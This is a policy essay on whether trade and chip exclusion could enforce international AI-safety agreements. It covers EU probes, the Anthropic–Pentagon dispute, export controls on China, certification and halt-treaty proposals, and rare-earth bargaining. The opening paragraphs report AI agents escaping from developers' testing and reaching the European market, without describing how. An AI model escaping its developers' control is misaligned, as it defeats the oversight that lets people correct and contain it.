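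In October, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and it received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

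Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts some research before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the Commission has to consider how the United States might respond to a fine.

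### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would exclude the company from the government's supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his department then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

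The government argued that a supplier should not be able to limit what the armed forces do with a lawful tool. Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, and these had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon worried, in the words of the judges who later ruled in its favour, that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic answered that openly enforcing a contract's terms is not sabotage, and that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI.

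Two courts reached different results, partly because the government had used two laws:

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Meaning of supply-chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Any manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

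In Washington, Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the second law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion under the second law remains in force while the request is pending.

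Anthropic had therefore held out for about nine months by the end of November. But government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to the company's prospectus, as described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its sales in the third quarter were also larger than in the whole first half of the year. In the compliance condition, *p* was high at first, because accepting the contract term would almost certainly have prevented the exclusion. But *L* was small, and accepting the term would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for safety with its staff and customers. The compliance condition predicts a refusal here, so the case isn't evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to losing a large part of its business.

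The indirect loss could still grow. Contractors may find it hard to tell whether using Claude in an accounting or personnel system counts as part of their defence work, so some may drop it entirely, much as banks drop lawful customers to be safe. The prospectus includes a warning to investors about possible "material revenue losses". The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work and said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

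Anthropic did comply with another American measure that year. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including those in the United States, to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the company restored the models. Anthropic responded differently to the two measures because it was free to refuse a contract, while defying an export order would have been illegal and could have threatened the whole company.

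The Pentagon case concerned one government's demand, not an international commitment. It also shows that exclusion can work against safety standards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. A developer that depended on defence contracts would have had much more reason than Anthropic to give up its limits.

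### Chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI, mainly to slow China's progress in military technology and AI. It has not offered to lift the restrictions if Chinese developers adopt particular safety measures or stop working with the army, so the controls can show how much computing power the United States can deny to China, but not whether losing access makes developers comply.

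American chipmakers obeyed the rules but redesigned their products to stay just within them. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. The United States banned the H800 in 2023 by setting limits based on computing speed alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but moves data in and out of its memory faster, so it is quite good at running finished models but much worse at training them.

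These redesigned chips help explain the success of DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 and claimed that it rivalled the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, rightly takes this as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent highly capable models. But DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The case therefore shows that the first rules were badly drawn, but Chinese developers may still need American chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money.

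China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. Huawei, which recovered after losing its American suppliers, makes the best-known ones. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia had sold roughly a million H20s in China in 2024. The official had an interest in showing that the controls worked, so Huawei's true capacity may have been higher.

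Smuggling is harder to measure. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, the network handled only a small part of the trade.

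In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI. The controls probably account for some of this gap, but American companies also started ahead and spend far more on data centres, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push AI work towards smugglers, foreign providers and other channels that regulators can't see. His evidence shows that some of this happens, but not how much. A developer that has to smuggle its chips will also usually get fewer at a higher price. His argument is stronger for finished models that anyone can download, because copying them costs almost nothing.

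China has won some relief from the controls through bargaining. The United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. The American commerce secretary linked the July decision to a deal over China's exports of rare-earth magnets. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By then Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying the H20, citing security risks and apparently also hoping to help Chinese chipmakers. An offer to restore sales may therefore matter less to China than it would have in 2022.

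## Could exclusion hold an international agreement on advanced AI together?

The United States has never offered China chips in return for safer AI. Some researchers have proposed agreements under which any country that regulates AI developers could trade freely, while any that refuses would lose access to chips, AI services or export markets. The threat of exclusion would probably persuade most countries that buy their AI from abroad to regulate. It would be much weaker against the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems, value their lead for military reasons and can retaliate.

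### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues have worked out a plan based on trade. A new International AI Organization would certify that countries, rather than companies, meet minimum rules on AI. This is called jurisdictional certification.

The organisation would start by setting standards. In the proposed version, each country would license training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence.

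An audit would then check whether a country had passed these rules and could enforce them, much as FATF does with its rules on money laundering. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its firms. Countries with leading developers would inspect their own firms, to keep foreign inspectors from learning technical secrets. That is sensible, but outside checks would be weakest in the countries whose developers matter most.

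Under the import rule, members would allow AI imports only if every country in the supply chain was certified. Under the export rule, they would refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

In the stronger form of the plan, a country must write both trade rules into its own law before it can be certified. Governments often leave punishment to others because they lose trade by imposing it. With the rules in law, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. That would raise *a*, the chance that defiance leads to exclusion, in the compliance condition.

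Trager and colleagues admit that this strength has a drawback, because the departure of one key country could lead others to leave in turn. Suppose AI-related trade is worth 3% of GDP to a small country, with 1.8% coming from the United States and its allies and 1.2% from China. While everyone is certified, losing its certificate would cost the country the full 3%. If China leaves, the country loses the 1.2% by keeping its certificate or the 1.8% by dropping it, so the advantage of staying falls from 3% to 0.6%. A country that traded more with China than with the American group would do better to leave too.

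As evidence that such schemes work, Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, despite a huge increase in passengers. They add that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But aircraft, radar and pilot training all improved over those 75 years, and countries can satisfy many of FATF's recommendations by passing laws.

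They also cite Hoffman and colleagues' survey of treaties to support the claim that agreements work best when they tie enforcement to trade and finance, but the survey included too few treaties with enforcement mechanisms to establish this.

### World trade law

World trade law would probably allow a narrow version of the plan. Trager and colleagues point out that WTO rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A government may have to show that its restriction is necessary, in which case WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would help, because the rules on technical barriers favour measures based on one. Under the necessity test, a ban on uncertified AI models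 would be easier to defend than a ban on cars designed with their help.

Trager and colleagues also rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests, which seems to let each government judge its own needs. WTO panels have read the exception more strictly since 2019, looking for a war or a comparable international emergency. A government that loses a case can still avoid a binding result by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

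### A halt enforced through chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping development instead of licensing it. They work at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

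Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Members would also move every group of more than 16 top chips into monitored data centres (16 such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025). They would restrict research that makes AI more capable, because better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips.

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, while members could usually buy chips freely. The agreement would therefore use access to chips to reward countries for joining and penalise them for staying out. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power inside member countries, unless the coalition ended that too. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could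 then disrupt its projects by other means.

Members that break the agreement could lose the use of chips they already own, whereas ordinary export bans only stop new supplies. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft also allows for devices that would let the coalition's governing council disable chips remotely.

However, the council would at first include only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Each would run its own intelligence and verification effort, and would probably have to rely on its own penalties in a serious dispute. The council's powers would be more useful against third countries than against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most.

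In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three kinds of incentive to join: a joint research laboratory, a share of AI technology and resources, and trade. They consider sharing and trade the most promising, but their own proposed treaty contains no trade penalty. Under the treaty, national AI safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause development that the institutes judged too dangerous. The proposal does not say what would happen to a government that let the development continue.

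A country that receives a shipment of AI chips can use them for years, whatever it does next, but if it rents computing power abroad, the provider can cut it off at once. Renting therefore preserves more of the country's incentive to comply, much as the EU keeps leverage by paying its recovery money in instalments. For the same reason, many governments that expect political disputes will prefer to own the chips.

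### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China are still far from any such treaty. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what information they would exchange.

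US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

None of this limits what either country may build, so exclusion would have nothing to enforce. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that experts expected a way for the two countries to notify each other about incidents, not comprehensive rules on AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. Such reporting could still help a later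 treaty, because a government can't prove it is keeping a promise about developers it doesn't monitor.

### A small importer and a leading power

The compliance condition shows why the same penalty could work on one country but not another. The figures below are invented, and the costs are annual shares of GDP.

| Country | *p* | Loss from exclusion | Share replaced | Saved by complying | Stakes (G + R) | Response |
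|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer, both leading powers in the agreement | 0.8 | 3% | 30% | 1.68% | 0.3% | Complies |
| Small importer, one leading power outside and willing to supply it | 0.8 | 3% | 90% | 0.24% | 0.3% | Defies |
| Leading power | 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | Defies |
| Leading power that fears the technology | 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | −5% | Complies |

The small importer has no advanced AI developer of its own. Complying costs it some regulators' salaries and the business of a few firms that wanted lax rules. It would comply even if it could replace 85% of what it would lose through exclusion. It would refuse only if a large outside supplier or freely available models could replace nearly all of it.

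The leading power makes many of its own chips and models, so it would lose less from exclusion and could replace more of what it lost. *p* is also lower for it, because other countries will hesitate to punish it. Its government thinks a lead in AI is worth 5% of GDP a year, mostly for military reasons. With these figures, exclusion would have to cost more than 20% of GDP to change its mind.

The last row changes only what the government believes. Suppose it concludes that carrying on adds a 1% chance each year of a disaster as costly as ten years of GDP. The expected loss is 10% of GDP a year, which turns its gain of 5% into a net loss of 5%. It would then comply even without the threat of a penalty, if stopping removed the danger. But a rival's AI could cause the same disaster, so the government would want proof that the rival had stopped too.

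Scher and colleagues are counting on this change of belief. They expect countries to join once leaders understand the danger, and they accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. The unenforced arms agreements at the end of the Cold War suggest that such a change can matter more than penalties, but it is much harder for a treaty to change leaders' beliefs than to impose penalties.

### Chips, markets and common rules

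AI chips are much easier to withhold than oil or clothing because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. Most countries would have no good alternative for years if the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan agreed to refuse them chips. Russia needed only willing buyers to redirect its oil. China is the main exception, since it makes some notable AI chips itself, but it can't yet make enough to supply everyone else too.

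Large markets give governments another form of leverage. Developers spend so much on training that they need customers abroad, and many would rather meet one standard than dozens. Trager and colleagues give the example of the EU's data protection law, which they say has influenced companies' privacy policies and the regulations of at least 120 countries. Companies that wanted to export might therefore press their own governments to seek certification, as industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines did over FATF's rules. This works best when the common standard is fairly cheap to meet. A developer would have much less reason to lobby for a rule that stopped it from training its next model.

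These advantages are good reasons to think exclusion could spread moderate safety rules. If most countries that buy and sell AI adopted the same licensing system, a reckless developer would have fewer places to go. Exclusion could achieve this even if it never changed a superpower's policy.

### What trade restrictions can't reach

A developer can gain a great deal from an advanced model without exporting it, by using it to write software, trade shares or do further AI research. An import ban would not affect any of these uses. The export rule could still limit the developer's supply of new chips, but not its use of chips it already had.

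Goods made with the help of AI are also hard to identify. Laboratories can test whether cotton came from Xinjiang, but a drug or a car part may carry no trace of the model that helped design it. Customs officials and regulators could enforce a ban limited to uncertified models and services, but it would leave out much of AI's economic value. A ban on everything made with uncertified AI could soon cover most manufactured goods, and exporters would have to prove which software every supplier had used. Members could instead copy Nordhaus's climate club and charge a single tariff on all goods from non-members, but this would cause a much larger trade dispute.

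Models that anyone can download weaken the penalty further. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit by mid-2025, and many of these are freely available. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using these models, so they would ban only large-scale further training. A country that wants useful AI, but not the very best, can therefore replace much of what it would lose if excluded.

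Military AI is a bigger gap. Trager and colleagues leave it out because they expect an agreement on civilian AI to be easier. But the same chips and many of the same models can serve both purposes. A government could also avoid the rules by putting a civilian project under its defence ministry. Scher and colleagues close this gap by covering all large-scale training, which also makes their agreement much harder for a military power to accept.

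### Whether inspectors could tell

In the aviation and fishing cases, governments knew exactly what they had to change. A limit on training calculations is almost as clear, but researchers disagree about where to set it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. The limit would also have to change as training became more efficient. Some researchers want to revise it every couple of months, which would give slower governments little time to comply.

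A rule based on how dangerous a model is would match the real concern more closely, but it would cause more disputes. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the British government's AI Security Institute has said its tests can't yet certify that a system is safe. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a country had broken the agreement.

Large breaches would be easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 or more top chips from their size and electricity use. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 chips and expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Research is even harder to police, since a few people with ordinary computers might develop a better training method. Exclusion can only deter breaches that other governments expect to discover, so it would work better against huge training projects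 than against the research that makes such projects unnecessary.

### Whether compliance would bring relief

A country also has to believe that compliance will get it the chips. Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient, because other considerations also determine who may buy the chips. This may not matter much for most countries, but it could undermine the whole offer to China. If the United States was certain to refuse chips to an uncertified China but had a 60% chance of refusing them to a certified one, *p* would be only 0.4.

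American policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, with exemptions for close allies. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. A foreign government that had reorganised its data centres to qualify would have gained nothing. A treaty could make the promise firmer by specifying when sales must resume, but the United States would then have to give up some of its freedom to restrict chip sales for other reasons.

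### Whether exclusion is fast enough

Sanctions that began in the 2010s and have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average. This understates how long sanctions last, because it leaves out those still in force. Some of the sanctions that ended also failed. AI can change a great deal in 2.7 years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the number would fall by a factor of about 19 over the same period.

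They calculate that someone with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group allowed outside monitored data centres, would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ calculations. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate for 2.7 years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in just over five weeks. The proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this. If that ban failed, the original limit could be largely ineffective by the end of a dispute of ordinary length.

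The estimate is a historical average, and progress comes unevenly. A single invention, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. Exclusion can also work much faster than the average sanction. ZTE accepted new terms within two months of losing its American suppliers. But a country with a stock of AI chips could keep using them for several years after being cut off. Cutting off rented computing power and foreign models would have an immediate effect, though mainly on countries that depend on them.

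An AI agreement would therefore have to get most of its compliance through the threat of exclusion, before imposing it. Its members would need to agree on the penalties in advance and apply them within weeks of a breach, somewhat like the snapback procedure for Iran. They would also need to act while the banned training still required a large, visible data centre.

### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China can each cut off something the other needs. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and factory machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a plant in Chicago for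 a week.

In May the two governments agreed to lower their tariffs, but the United States soon accused China of holding back export licences and restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more exports. The United States lifted the software restrictions in early July, shortly before it allowed sales of the H20 chip again.

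A more serious round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced controls on five more metals and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule.

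Each government got the other to withdraw a recent measure, but most older restrictions stayed in place. China kept its April licensing system, and the United States kept its ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The bargain also covered tariffs and other trade disputes, so we can't say how much China's rare earth controls achieved alone. But they did make adding new restrictions more damaging for the United States.

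In an AI agreement, this would lower *a* for China. Before cutting off China's chips for a breach, the American government would have to consider whether carmakers and weapons factories could manage without Chinese magnets. China would face a similar calculation if the United States broke the agreement. This mutual vulnerability could help hold a treaty together, as it does in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, but only if both governments want the treaty and agree on what counts as a breach. In 2025 they used their leverage to win back trade, and neither asked the other to make AI safer.

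The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and the two governments agreed to extend it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In September they were still working on American complaints about rare-earth shortages, InfoCom reported. Both countries have been trying to depend less on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. China has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If these efforts succeed, each country will have less to lose from exclusion by the time they negotiate limits on AI.
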